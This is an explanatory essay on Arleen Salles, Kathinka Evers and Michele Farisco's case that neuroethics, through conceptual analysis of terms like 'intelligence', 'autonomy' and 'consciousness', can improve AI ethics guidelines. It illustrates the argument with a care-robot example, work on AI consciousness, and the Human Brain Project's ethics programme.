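# Arleen Salles on what neuroethics can contribute to AI ethics and regulation

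## What did Salles and her co-authors find missing in AI ethics?

Arleen Salles is a philosopher who studies the ethical and conceptual questions raised by brain research. She co-founded the Institute of Neuroethics, a think tank in Atlanta, and founded and directs Neuroética Buenos Aires, according to *Responsible conceptualization*, the Fischell Institute's announcement of one of her lectures. She was also a senior researcher at Uppsala University in Sweden until 2023, according to her biography at CPDP, a privacy and data protection conference.

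At Uppsala she worked with the philosophers Kathinka Evers and Michele Farisco, partly within the Human Brain Project, a large EU-funded research programme. In 2022 they published a paper in the journal *Neuroethics*, with Farisco as first author, on what neuroethics could offer the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. AI ethics had by then produced many guidelines for governments, companies and engineers. Farisco, Evers and Salles thought that the drafters relied on words they had not examined, including "intelligence" and "autonomy", and that neuroethicists had been working on the same words for years. Other scholars had already recommended contact between the two fields, but Farisco wrote on The Ethics Blog, which Uppsala's research ethics centre runs, that nobody had argued for it systematically.

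### Neuroethics and its three forms

Neuroethics is the study of the philosophical, ethical, legal and social questions raised by brain science and its technologies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics* entry traces serious attention to the subject to 2002, when the Dana Foundation brought together neuroscientists, ethicists and others at a conference called *Neuroethics: Mapping the Field*. One participant, the columnist William Safire, defined neuroethics as the examination of what is right and wrong in treating, perfecting or manipulating the human brain. Another, Adina Roskies, soon proposed a still influential division between the "ethics of neuroscience", which concerns what researchers and doctors may do to a brain, and the "neuroscience of ethics", which covers what brain research reveals about moral thinking.

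Farisco, Evers and Salles draw roughly the same line between applied neuroethics, which deals with practical problems such as the privacy of neural data, and empirical neuroethics, which uses findings about the brain to inform questions such as what moral reasoning or choice is. They add a third branch, fundamental neuroethics, which examines the concepts and assumptions of brain science to inform ethical judgement. Its practitioners ask what "consciousness" means to a neuroscientist and to a moral philosopher, and whether the two meanings bear on each other. Before drawing an ethical lesson from a finding, they also ask what assumptions went into it.

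One of their examples is that neuroscientists mostly describe the brain from outside, in terms that any observer can check. Consciousness and experience are subjective, so the authors think an outside description alone cannot be enough to assess them. The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux made this point in 1983, when he asked for introspective reports alongside anatomical and physical measurement. Evers later took up his "informed materialism" in fundamental neuroethics. The authors add that few neuroscientists express or pursue this view.

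These forms are not sharply distinct, since all neuroethics needs some analysis of concepts, as the authors admit. Critics have also doubted that the field differs enough from bioethics to be a discipline at all. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that disciplines are at least partly social constructs and that people are doing useful work under this name. That is reasonable, but it also means that the name alone gives neuroethicists no authority when they offer help to a neighbouring field.

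### What the guidelines leave out

Farisco, Evers and Salles find a common pattern in AI guidelines. The drafters want AI to be designed and used ethically, and they worry that people have too little understanding of the technology, and too little power over it, to make good decisions. They usually follow the model of professional codes such as those of medicine, starting with a few general principles (dignity, autonomy, beneficence, justice), adding others that suit technology (transparency, accountability), and deriving recommendations from them.

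Such principle-based guidelines are often criticised as too abstract to act on. To address this, the EU's expert group on AI turned its guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for developers after a trial with outside organisations that ended in December 2019. It presented the checklist in July 2020, according to the European Commission. In their 2022 paper, Salles and her co-authors share this criticism but add another that no checklist can address. They say drafters seldom ask what their central terms mean, how the meaning shifts from one context to another, and whether the different meanings are relevant to each other.

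Their two main examples date from 2019. The first is the guidelines for "trustworthy AI" from that same EU group. The group, an independent body set up by the Commission, published them on 8 April (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). It calls AI ethics a sub-field of applied ethics and asks that AI be lawful, ethical and robust, where "ethical" means adhering to ethical principles and values. The second example is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a book-length document from the engineers' association IEEE. It sets out eight general principles, including human rights, well-being, accountability and competence, and also refers to applied ethics.

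Both documents plainly work down from principles, which supports the diagnosis. The label "applied ethics" is better supported for the EU group, which uses it as a definition. In the IEEE document, the phrase introduces a passage on bringing applied ethics into education and research, so it is weak evidence of how the contributors conceived AI ethics as a whole.

The charge that drafters take their words for granted applies fairly well to the EU group. Its definition of AI, quoted in the journal Revista IDEES, covers systems that perceive their environment, interpret data, reason and decide on the best action. The group words some of this carefully, explaining perceiving as acquiring data and offering "processing the information" as an alternative to "reasoning". But it doesn't explain "deciding", although much of AI ethics depends on whether a machine decides anything.

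The charge fits the IEEE document much less well. Its contributors open one chapter by warning against "uncritically attributing classical concepts of anthropomorphic autonomy to machines", and they extend the warning to the term "artificial intelligence". They observe that computer scientists use such words mainly as metaphors, but that the public may not understand them that way, which can mislead political debate. They argue that machines cannot have autonomy in the sense that applies to living beings, though a machine that operates independently in certain contexts under implemented rules may be autonomous in a narrower sense. They want both senses clearly defined early in development, and recommend starting with John Stuart Mill on free will and civil liberty. The initiative had also commissioned a glossary, Jordan, Day and Ingram (2017), *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous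 and Intelligent Systems*.

This is close to the work that Farisco, Evers and Salles say is missing, and it appears in one of the two documents they use as examples. A narrower criticism still holds, because this conceptual analysis had little effect on the wording of the document's rules. The chapter on autonomy is separate from the list of principles, where the contributors still call for a discoverable basis for every "decision" of a system and a clear rationale for "all decisions made".

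### Ethics before and after the fact

Salles and her co-authors call the prevailing approach *ex post* AI ethics, from the Latin for "after the event". Its practitioners mostly identify and manage the issues that a technology raises, often neglecting basic concepts. Salles and her co-authors compare an ethics that always comes late to the owl of Minerva, Hegel's image for philosophy, which flies only at dusk. They contrast this approach with *ex ante* AI ethics, in which ethicists clarify the basic concepts first, so that the results can shape both the technology and the rules for it.

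Salles and her co-authors distinguish the two approaches partly by timing, as the Latin suggests, but more by whether anyone has examined the foundations. A committee that forecasts the problems care robots will cause in ten years is acting early, but if its members never ask what caring for someone consists in, their work still has the fault that the authors associate with *ex post* ethics. In practice, as the authors say, the two approaches shade into each other and differ in emphasis. They want conceptual work to complement the study of consequences, not replace it.

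They also relate the distinction to other scholars' division of AI ethics into issues with particular applications such as machine learning, social and political issues of the digital society, and metaphysical questions about reality and humanity. Guideline drafters concentrate on the first two. Salles and her co-authors object that nobody can fully assess these without examining the metaphysical assumptions, because the terms involved already contain them.

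### From concepts to norms

Their case for neuroethics can be set out in four steps.

1. AI ethics relies on concepts, such as intelligence, consciousness and the status of human beings, that neuroethicists have analysed since their field began.
2. AI guidelines leave these concepts largely unexamined.
3. How people understand a term shapes the norms they build on it, and can bias them.
4. AI ethics and regulation would therefore gain from neuroethics, both in content, since many of the analyses exist already, and in method, since AI ethicists could adopt the way neuroethicists produce them.

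AI research and brain science use overlapping concepts. In *Neuroethics and AI ethics*, Salles and Farisco (2024) point out that AI researchers speak of learning, neurons and synapses, sometimes in altered senses, while brain scientists still describe the brain as an information-processing device. They propose a three-step analysis in which one determines whether a notion applies to AI at all before considering its ethical relevance and value.

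The claim that understanding shapes norms matters more to the argument. To support it, the 2022 paper cites Salles, Evers and Farisco (2020), *Anthropomorphism in AI*. Anthropomorphism is the habit of describing things as if they had human traits. Scholars had often discussed it among the public, especially in attitudes to social robots. Salles, Evers and Farisco looked for it in the language of computer scientists, designers and programmers, with particular attention to brain-inspired AI, whose designers deliberately copy some features of the brain.

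They found it there too, and Pär Segerdahl set out the consequences in a summary for The Ethics Blog. Talk of artificial neurons and synapses adds a neuroscientific picture to the psychological one already present in words like "understanding". It can hide how machines differ from human intelligence, and it ties AI development to the brain as the favoured model. It can also tempt brain researchers to treat AI as a model of how brains work. And it feeds hype by making machines sound as though they already work like brains.

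These are mostly effects on research and public expectations. Farisco points to a possible link to norms when he asks on The Ethics Blog how calling a machine an intelligent agent affects the way people attribute responsibility to machines and humans. If officials describe a benefits program as an agent that "refused" a claim, people can more easily lose sight of the officials who chose the program and set its criteria. This mechanism is plausible, but *Anthropomorphism in AI* is a conceptual review and does not measure how often such wording has changed an actual rule.

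Writers in different fields share the underlying worry. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they had to prove. He told them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something, as Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* recounts. *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, a 2024 paper on language technology, treats the claim that Google's LaMDA model was sentient as part of a wider habit among researchers in the field. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, argue that the deepest source of confusion about AI may be its technical vocabulary. In medicine, Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, asks colleagues to replace "artificial intelligence" with more specific terms when they discuss useful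 applications.

### Why neuroethics?

So the claim about language has wide support, but that support complicates the conclusion. McDermott was an AI researcher, Floridi directs a centre for digital ethics, Nobre works in psychology and brain science, and Fraser's field is cardiology. All of them examined AI's vocabulary without calling on neuroethics, which suggests that the need to analyse these concepts doesn't by itself show that neuroethicists should help do it.

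Farisco, Evers and Salles concede much of this. They grant that academic AI ethics already includes theoretical and foundational work, and they direct their criticism mainly at guidelines. They name other approaches that could contribute, including "4E" cognition, which treats thinking as something that brain, body and surroundings shape together, and neurophenomenology, which combines first-person reports with scientific measurement. They also accept that some recommendations hold however one defines the terms. The IEEE document's principle that operators should have the skills for safe operation seems to be an example, since it is sound whether or not the machine is intelligent in any deep sense. But they argue that without conceptual analysis, guidelines will remain limited in scope and effectiveness.

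Salles and her co-authors justify choosing neuroethics in particular by saying that fundamental neuroethics specifically aims to inform ethical analysis. This fairly distinguishes it from 4E cognition and neurophenomenology, which are ways of studying the mind, because someone would still have to connect their results to questions of right and wrong. But it does little to distinguish neuroethics from AI ethics itself, since AI ethicists who analyse concepts also do so to inform ethical judgement.

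In a footnote, Salles and Farisco write that computing ethics, digital ethics, information ethics and machine ethics could all work productively with AI ethics, but that the boundaries between those fields and AI ethics may be blurred. They contrast these fields with neuroethics, which is not usually considered an ethics of technology. This makes neuroethics a more distinct partner, though whether it is a better one depends on what neuroethicists know that AI ethicists do not.

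Neuroethicists plainly know more where AI meets the brain. The 2022 paper lists brain-computer interfaces that use AI, AI-based enhancement of mental abilities, and systems that predict people's choices or profile their personalities. All of these raise issues of consent, privacy and liability, but they also involve assumptions about human agency and autonomy, which neuroethicists have long dealt with in brain research. The case for neuroethics is much weaker for a credit-scoring program or an automated timetable, where a good philosopher of technology might serve as well.

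It is also unclear whether outside help is needed. According to the Social Science Research Council, Floridi and Nobre conclude optimistically that technical meanings adjust themselves and that a field can drop misleading associations as its knowledge grows. If they are right, the confusion may pass without neuroethicists. But regulators cannot always wait, since they have to write rules while the meanings of terms are still changing. This gives some support to the call for early analysis, though it leaves open who should do it.

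Farisco, Evers and Salles expect neuroethics to gain from the exchange as well. AI ethics could draw attention to neglected aspects of old problems and push neuroethicists to rethink notions such as human identity and agency, including whether something nonhuman could be an agent. This might be uncomfortable, because neuroethicists developed their concepts largely with living brains in mind, and a possible agent without a brain would force them to say how much of each concept depends on biology.

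## How would their three-step analysis of concepts work?

In their 2022 paper, Farisco, Evers and Salles reduce the conceptual analysis they recommend to three questions. Anyone who wants to apply a concept such as autonomy or intelligence to AI would answer them in order.

1. Can one attribute the notion to AI, and does AI offer a new understanding of it?
2. If one can attribute it, is it ethically relevant, so that it calls for ethical assessment at all?
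3. If it is relevant, what is its ethical value, meaning its significance and its consequences for what people ought to do?

Each question depends on answering yes to the previous one. The second half of the first question allows for concepts to change. For instance, people tend to deny that a machine that beats them at chess or Go is "really" intelligent, and AI researchers now distinguish narrow intelligence, which works in one domain, from general intelligence.

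In an earlier paper, *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Farisco, Evers and Salles discussed whether AI should replace human carers. The paper does not yet use the three questions, but it contains enough detail to try the method out on a robot that looks after elderly people.

### A robot that cares for elderly people

Suppose a care home wants a robot to replace some of its staff. The obvious concept to start with is intelligence, which has no agreed definition. Farisco and colleagues borrow one from the brain researcher Gerhard Roth, who defines it as flexible behaviour and the capacity to innovate, both of which help an organism preserve itself. By this definition, even single-celled organisms have a minimal form of intelligence, since they can learn and remember. Such intelligence requires needs but not awareness. Emotion connects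 an organism's intelligence to its goals by marking some things as more valuable to it than others.

On the first question, the robot may count as intelligent, at least in part, because AI researchers also define intelligence by the pursuit of goals and adaptation to circumstances. The authors think the robot differs from a living thing in where its goals come from, since a living thing has preferences because it has needs. The robot may correctly label a human emotion, but they doubt that it feels anything with the person, so their answer for emotion is no.

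The second question covers whether emotion is relevant to care, and the authors give several arguments that it is. Some philosophers hold that acting with the appropriate feeling is morally better than doing the same thing without it. Empathy also helps carers notice needs they might otherwise miss. The authors cite research linking empathy to better results for patients and pupils. Old people often lose their most important memories and, with them, part of their sense of who they are. The authors think human empathy gives these people a relief that no robot could provide, at least in 2020.

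They also found that AI lacks what they call abductive reasoning, the skill of explaining behaviour by a guess that goes beyond the obvious reading. Someone who cries is probably in pain, but may be crying for joy, and a baby may cry because it has no other way to ask for something. A patient may dread a medicine that he knows is good for him, and a robot that only tracks his physical condition would miss this. They wrote that such inferences were "out of reach for AI", and they warned of "artificial stupidity", meaning decisions that plainly do not fit the situation.

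They answer the third question by urging caution. However intelligent the robot may be, the home should address the robot's lack of ethically valued features before it replaces human carers. They do not oppose AI in care, and they accept that it can assist the staff.

Their arguments about emotion vary in strength. They link good results to the empathy that carers *show*, and a patient might benefit from a convincing display of it. A robot might also notice needs without feeling anything, for example by detecting that a resident has stopped eating. Only their claim that feeling makes care morally better requires felt emotion, and they acknowledge that this claim goes against a long tradition of judging an act's moral value by its rationality.

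### Where the steps need repair

Taken literally, the method would not have produced this result, because the case for caution rests on features that AI lacks. The robot has no emotion, so the analysis of emotion stops at the first question, before anyone asks whether emotion matters in care. A simple fix would be to also ask whether a missing feature is ethically relevant, but the 2022 formula does not include that question.

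Simulated emotion is a harder case because it raises a serious ethical question even if the robot has no real emotions. Engineers could give the robot a resident's personal details and program it to act warmly. Farisco and colleagues say that it would still feel nothing, and that one must then ask whether such deception is permissible, whether or not the resident detects it. They add that nobody had examined its long-term consequences.

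One could apply the three steps again to "display of emotion", which a robot is clearly capable of. The display is ethically relevant because it affects what residents feel and believe. Its value will vary, because a resident who knows the robot is a machine and enjoys its company anyway is in a different position from one whose dementia leads her to think it is a friend. The method can therefore handle simulation, but only if someone thinks to apply it to the right concept.

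The conclusion that AI has no real emotions is also open to doubt. For simplicity, the paper defines emotions as the brain's capacity to attach value to things, and values as responses to reward signals. It also describes modern AI as reaching decisions through reward signals. By that definition, some AI systems would seem to have a rudimentary form of emotion. Farisco later answered on The Ethics Blog that a program may sort good things from bad without evaluating anything for itself or experiencing the evaluation. This distinction is plausible, but it makes the verdict on emotion depend on whether the machine is conscious, rather than on reward signals alone.

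Values also come in earlier than the order of the questions suggests. The 2022 paper says in a footnote that, for simplicity, its scheme leaves out the background values that affect conceptual analysis and may bias it. It adds that the meaning people give to a term often results from an evaluation. For example, if "care" means keeping someone clean, fed and safe, a robot may be able to provide it, but if it includes concern for the person, the robot fails at the first question. Whoever chose that definition has already settled much of the ethical issue. It would be safer to treat the steps as a loop, returning to the first question after the third.

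### Should a machine reason as people do?

In *The Human Side of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary published alongside the 2020 paper, Butkus (2020) agrees that emotion is critical to human morality but questions whether human moral reasoning is worth copying. People's judgement shifts with how a question is framed, and they favour their own group and give in to peer pressure. The social development that made people sensitive to emotional cues also left them with these faults, and engineers who made a machine think like a person might build them in.

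He does not regard pure logic as a safe alternative. A machine that only maximised the general benefit might approve of experiments on unwilling people, and one that only followed rules might tell the blunt truth without compassion. But he thinks that machines could develop moral principles of their own, and he does not see why Farisco, Evers and Salles consider this unlikely. As evidence, he cites machine learning and AI systems that developed novel language. These show that machines can find unexpected solutions to the tasks people set them, but they are weak evidence that machines can find moral ones. He also admits that humanity might be just one more variable in a morality developed by machines.

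Their text answers part of this. They never say that AI should copy human reasoning, only that certain jobs call for something AI lacks. They accept that non-human moral reasoning is possible in theory, though they give little argument for thinking it unlikely, and they ask whether anyone needs morally competent machines. Salles and Farisco later came close to Butkus's position on the dangers of copying. *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI* (Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024), which they wrote with other researchers from the Human Brain Project, warns that AI modelled on the brain may reproduce the brain's limitations and biases.

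Their text is less useful on the flaws of human carers. Under their criterion, the care home considers what the robot lacks, but human carers lack things too, such as patience at the end of a double shift. A fair assessment would compare the robot with the carers the home can actually hire. Butkus does not take his argument this far. He asks why anyone would want to reduce human contact at all and doubts that artificial carers are the right response to a staff shortage. He also notes that people in Japan seem much more willing than Americans to accept care from robots, which suggests that the third question may have different answers in different places. He calls the authors' caution reasonable.

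### Consciousness, and what to do when unsure

Felt emotion requires consciousness, and whether we can attribute consciousness to AI depends on what we take consciousness to be. Salles and Farisco set out three views. On the first, consciousness is a biological phenomenon and its biology is crucial, so conscious AI is impossible and ethical worry about it is groundless. On the second, functionalism, consciousness results from the right computation, so conscious AI is conceivable even if nobody can build it yet. On the third, consciousness has several dimensions, and engineers might replicate some of them. Salles and Farisco say that on the last two views the worry is possibly premature and misleading, but not misplaced.

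This shows where the disagreement lies, but it is little help to someone who does not know which view is right. She cannot simply adopt the word "groundless", because it applies only if the biological view is true. If she thinks that view has a 90% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong there is a 10% chance that some future system will be able to suffer, the overall risk is 1%. Whether that deserves attention depends on how many copies of the system people would run, how badly each might suffer and what precautions would cost. She needs this information to answer the third question, but analysing the concept does not provide it.

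Some work now addresses this uncertainty directly, including *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025). At the start of a European project on artificial awareness, Farisco asked what would follow if people had already created aware machines without recognising it and were treating them as unaware. He concluded that the matter deserves investigation whatever one's background beliefs. For people who are undecided, this conclusion is a better guide than the three conditional verdicts.

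Farisco (2025) described work with Evers on how to tell whether an AI system is conscious. AI systems learn from human data to reflect human traits, so a chatbot's statement that it is in pain is not good evidence of pain. Researchers call this the gaming problem. Farisco and Evers compare five strategies for dealing with it, which start from biological life, the human brain, other conscious animals, theories of consciousness and a list of agreed indicators, respectively. They recommend combining all five, since consciousness has several dimensions and a wider range of evidence is harder to game. This is a sensible way to collect evidence, but a system might do well by a computational theory and badly by a test that requires life. The original disagreement would then return as a dispute over how much each test should count.

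Salles did not co-write that work, nor two earlier papers in which Evers and Farisco explored artificial consciousness with other colleagues. In *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness* (2024), Evers, Farisco and colleagues propose comparing the "profiles" of different beings instead of ranking them on one scale. An animal or machine might be far behind humans in understanding meaning but ahead in sensory richness, or have a dimension that humans lack, such as echolocation. They also warn against an "analytical fallacy", in which someone treats a conclusion drawn from a theory as an empirical discovery, though nobody has independently confirmed the theory. For example, if a theory equates consciousness with integrated information, a researcher who measures integration in a machine and declares it conscious has assumed what needed to be shown.

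They test the analysis on awareness, for which they set two minimal conditions: a system must select relevant information, and it must intentionally use that information to reach its goals. One of their examples is a robot that switches between planning ahead and a more habitual way of choosing actions that takes less computation. The robot meets the first condition because it selects information that serves its goals, but they decline to call it intentional, because its designers set its rewards and nothing indicates an inner drive. Yet Farisco, writing about the same research on the blog, takes such robots to show that awareness "can already be engineered and reproduced". That claim goes further than the paper. Asking the first of the three questions should reveal this kind of mistake.

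Evers and colleagues concede that their approach gives no definitive answer on whether a machine has subjective experience. In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024), Farisco, Evers and Changeux rule out human-like consciousness in present AI but leave open the possibility, in principle, of a very different artificial form. They ask researchers to specify which level or type of consciousness they mean. *Just aware enough* (2026), which cites both papers, also takes awareness as its narrower target and deals with how to evaluate it across artificial systems.

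### Which claims about AI have aged

These analyses combine claims about meaning with claims about what machines can do. For example, "learning" can refer to a change in a network's connections or to gaining experience that one can apply to other situations. That is a claim about meaning, so no new machine can refute it. Whether AI can apply what it has learned to other situations is a factual question, and the answer can change.

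Salles and Farisco make both kinds of claim in a single passage. They object that the word "learning" leads people to credit AI with competence, flexibility and even wisdom. To support this, they say AI systems depend on their training data, generalise far less than people do and lack the human creativity to solve new kinds of problem.

By late 2026, the factual part of Salles and Farisco's 2024 claim no longer holds as they wrote it. AI systems have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, and those proofs could not have been in their training data. One could still defend a much weaker claim, that proving a theorem is a familiar kind of task even when the theorem is new.

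Similar claims appear in the earlier papers. In 2020, Farisco and colleagues wrote that self-learning AI had succeeded only in limited settings, notably games such as chess, Go and poker. In the 2024 paper on brain-inspired AI, Farisco and colleagues still called AI narrow, relying on a work from 2019. They also quoted a 2018 list of human abilities that AI could not fully replicate, including communicating in natural language, although they discuss ChatGPT's impressive progress later in the same paper. Some of this evidence was out of date by the time they published it.

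They did qualify their claims with phrases such as "to date" and "at present". In the same 2024 paper, they also separate technical limits, which progress may remove, from conceptual ones, which may require a different approach to AI. These qualifications are fair, but they mean that the first question has to be answered again whenever the machines change.

This means that one of the two reasons for caution about the care robot no longer holds in its original form. A current chatbot can readily list joy, grief or an unmet need as reasons why someone might cry, so such explanations are no longer out of reach for AI. Mathematical proofs don't show whether a robot would reliably pick the right explanation for a particular resident. Anyone who still wants to cite "artificial stupidity" as a reason for caution needs evidence from trials in care homes.

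The authors' view of moral agency needs new support too. In 2020 they doubted that AI could be a moral agent, partly because an agent must be able to give reasons for its decisions, and they contrasted moral justification with applying rules to predefined notions. Current language models generate reasons fluently and do not work by applying such rules. The authors could still argue that generating a reason differs from acting on it, but they would need to defend that claim.

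The conclusions that rest on felt emotion have held up better. A machine can prove a theorem without caring about anyone, so the call for caution is as justified as it was in 2020 if good care requires feeling and AI feels nothing. Whether AI feels anything is a factual question, and the evidence about consciousness is unsettled. The worry about deception has become more pressing, because the better a robot simulates affection, the more easily a lonely or confused person will believe it is real.

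## How did they put the approach into practice in research?

In their 2022 paper, Farisco, Evers and Salles address possible doubts about whether philosophers could do conceptual analysis within a working research programme. They cite the Human Brain Project, where philosophers worked with experts in AI, brain modelling and robotics. Some joined the scientific teams. They also interviewed scientists, wrote papers with them, helped write opinions on the social effects of the research, and discussed it with the public.

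They looked for terms that could distort an ethical assessment if nobody examined them. They asked how scientists define an "autonomous agent", what "learning" means technically, what role biological plausibility plays, and what it means to "simulate brain activity".

The phrase "simulate brain activity" can mean different things. A model may reproduce the activity of a brain network without reproducing its wiring, because different circuits can produce the same activity. Engineers may also copy a physical process directly, for example by letting a capacitor discharge instead of digitally calculating how a signal fades. Anyone who worries that a simulated brain might suffer needs to know which kind of simulation the scientists have built.

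### What eight years of ethics work achieved

Farisco, Evers and Salles called this collaboration a work in progress and reported no measured effect. Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues (2021) assessed it more fully in *From Responsible Research and Innovation to responsibility by design*. All of them, including Salles and Farisco, belonged to the project's team for responsible research and innovation. Under this approach, which the European Commission has promoted, researchers, funders and the public share responsibility for steering science towards socially desirable goals. That responsibility goes beyond obeying the law or answering for harm afterwards.

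The project tested the idea on a large scale, with a budget of about €450 million over ten years and more than 100 partner organisations. The team believed that no other project had invested as much in responsible research. The team organised its work under four headings: anticipation, reflection, engagement and action. Philosophical analysis came under reflection. In the first seven years, three large public events or campaigns reached more than 3,300 citizens. The team published opinions on data protection, on military and other "dual" uses of research, and on AI. Each scientific subproject also had a rapporteur, who regularly described its ethical issues in a one-page document.

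After eight years, Stahl and colleagues concluded that success was "difficult to prove". They could count papers, workshops and ethics approvals but could not easily judge their value. They also struggled to follow a citizen's recommendation through the project's many groups, or to find evidence of the broader change in research culture they hoped for.

Some of the obstacles they describe bear directly on the methods that the 2022 paper recommends:

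- Legal compliance tended to dominate the agenda. When the EU's data protection regulation came into force, it got wide attention and prompted talk of moving resources to a new data protection post. Conceptual analysis has no such deadline.
- Some scientists regarded time spent on ethical issues as a distraction, though others were eager to take part.
- Co-writing papers across disciplines could be risky for researchers, because universities still often judge them for promotion within a single discipline.
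- Some scientists questioned whether the team had a mandate to make recommendations at all, and what status its published opinions had.

The team members also continued to disagree about what "responsible research and innovation" meant, even though they ask others to define their terms. They reported this disagreement openly.

Two of the ethics team's opinions influenced what the project did next. The project's governing bodies set up a working group to act on the opinion about dual use, and they suggested a wider collaboration between disciplines on the issues in the AI opinion. These responses are the best sign that the team's work had an effect, but they don't establish that conceptual analysis led to them or that the research improved.

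Other accounts also come from within the project, including the self-assessment *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project* (2018) and *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), the anthology Bitsch edited for the project's final summit. Insiders know the work best, but it would be much stronger evidence if outsiders compared the project with a similar one that had no embedded philosophers.

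### Four levels for brain-inspired AI

The 2024 method for brain-inspired AI came out of the same collaboration. Farisco and Salles developed it with seven colleagues from several disciplines. It sorts practical ethical issues into four levels: how AI works (operational), how people use it (instrumental), how people see it and themselves in relation to it (relational), and its social and economic costs and consequences (societal).

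One change can have effects at several levels. If a brain-inspired chip needs less power, that is an operational benefit. It may also make AI cheaper and so give more people access to it, which is a societal benefit.

Farisco and colleagues try the method on language processing. Some researchers have added "spiking" units, which send brief pulses as neurons do, to deep learning systems, hoping to save energy and improve the handling of language. The table lists one benefit and one risk that the authors expect at each level if brain-inspired methods succeed.

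| Level | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | More efficient processing, through shortcuts based on how often things occur in natural language | Harder testing, because there are more possible commands, so biased or unsuitable output may go unnoticed |
| Instrumental | Easier use, because people can give instructions in a richer vocabulary | More invasive processing of sensitive personal data |
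| Relational | More positive attitudes towards AI | Hype and misplaced trust |
| Societal | Cheaper systems that more people can use | New forms of economic exploitation, for example through an unequal ability to profile users |

Any AI that became better at language would raise these risks, whether or not it copied the brain, and ordinary chatbots already raise all of them.

The relational benefit is also doubtful. The authors expect people to feel more warmly towards brain-inspired AI partly because of anthropomorphism, which they also blame for misplaced trust. A user who likes a system more because it seems brain-like gains little unless the system deserves that trust. Salles had already warned about anthropomorphism in 2020.

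The authors' general list for brain-inspired AI contains six risks, two of which are clearly specific to it. One is that developers can copy only some levels of the brain, such as its cells, and may not make this limit clear to the public. The other is that developers choose those levels in advance, and so may leave out a feature the system needs. For instance, a network built from very simple model neurons may be worse at learning concepts that build on one another.

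The risk of "brain hacking", meaning unauthorised access to or influence over someone's mental states, is partly specific to brain-inspired AI. It might add to the knowledge that criminals need, but so might other brain research. Any humanlike AI could cause hype or unsettle people's beliefs about human identity, although the label "brain-inspired" may make both worse. The authors concede that the last risk, a concentration of power in a few companies, is not exclusive to brain-inspired AI, since the free and paid versions of ChatGPT already give people unequal access.

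They conclude that brain-inspired AI raises some new practical issues and worsens some old ones. This is fair, but most of the practical issues they list are old ones. They use four levels, which help as a checklist for noticing issues but give no way to weigh one against another. For example, they expect cheaper hardware to widen access and expensive expertise to concentrate power, but a government deciding what to fund would need to know which effect is likely to be larger.

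In the more distinctive, foundational part of the analysis, the authors examine the goals and concepts behind brain-inspired AI. If the goal is to "improve" AI, they ask what counts as an improvement and for whom. If it is to make AI more autonomous, they ask what that would do to human autonomy and how people think about it.

Above all, they ask why engineers should take the brain as a model. Some of its features may reflect the limits of biology rather than good design. Neurons communicate in spikes, but copper carries signals better than cell membranes do, so a chip may not need spikes. The brain probably doesn't use exact backpropagation, a standard way of training artificial networks by tracing errors back through their layers. Yet systems trained this way have matched or beaten people at some tasks. The authors suspect people may favour the brain because they find it hard to imagine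 any other kind of intelligence.

Copying the brain may introduce new biases as well. If developers calibrate a system on data from adult brains, they may miss important ways young brains differ. Such questions arise only when someone decides to imitate a brain, so they support the claim that copying the brain raises new issues much better than the language case does.

### Responsible conceptualization

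In their 2024 paper on neuroethics and AI ethics, Salles and Farisco called this kind of work "responsible conceptualization". It means clarifying the concepts of science and technology to improve the research, the ethical debate about it and decisions about the issues it raises. They think advocates of responsible research and innovation have usually overlooked it. Connecting responsible conceptualization to responsible research makes sense, because citizens who misunderstand a technology can't tell scientists whether they want it.

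Salles and Farisco want neuroethicists and AI ethicists to work together on terms that both fields use, such as "autonomy" and "decision-making". The two groups would compare how each field understands a term and why, identify hidden assumptions, trace the practical consequences and look for ways to bridge the differences. Salles and Farisco also ask for a definition that holds across disciplines. This may be too ambitious, since two fields can have good reasons to use a word differently. They also make a more modest request, that researchers know how the other field uses the word, and this by itself would prevent many misunderstandings.

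Salles gave a virtual lecture on responsible conceptualization on 20 November 2025. In the abstract, which the Fischell Institute published, she argues that it should be a core part of any attempt to make research responsible. She says that vague concepts in neuroscience and AI often lead to confusion, hype and misplaced expectations, and that clarity is necessary for productive science, ethical discussion, trustworthy communication and effective policy. Two of the cases that she and Farisco discuss support her claim about communication better than her claim about science.

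### The "digital twin" of a brain

A digital twin is a computer model that stays linked to a particular physical object, such as an aircraft, so that engineers can monitor the object and predict faults. Researchers in the Human Brain Project used the term for models of individual patients' brains. In *Epistemic Challenges of Digital Twins & Virtual Brains*, Evers and Salles (2021) examined whether the term was suitable, drawing on advice from Viktor Jirsa and Maxime Guye, two of the scientists who developed the models.

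To build such a model, researchers map the connections in a patient's brain from scans, then adjust the model until its simulated signals match the patient's recorded ones. One use is in epilepsy that drugs cannot control, where surgeons may try to remove the tissue that starts the seizures. In an early group of patients, some models pointed to diseased regions that doctors had not suspected, and those patients did worse after surgery. This suggests that the models can detect diseased tissue that doctors miss.

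Evers and Salles accept that these models meet the main technical conditions for a twin: a seamless connection, real-time data exchange and a one-to-one match with a particular brain. But the models reproduce only selected functions. A fully realistic copy would have to describe the position and momentum of every molecule, which is impossible. To add detail that a patient's scans lack, researchers may have to use data from other brains, including those of dead people.

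Someone who hears "digital twin" may imagine a complete copy of a brain. They may expect the model to predict everything about the patient, or wonder whether the copy has a moral status of its own. Evers and Salles also find "virtual brain" misleading because it suggests a whole brain. They consider "computational brain model" or "targeted brain model" instead. The word "targeted" could help a patient see that the model covers only part of what the brain does, and ask which part. But Jirsa pointed out that such terms are so general that they could apply to almost any model.

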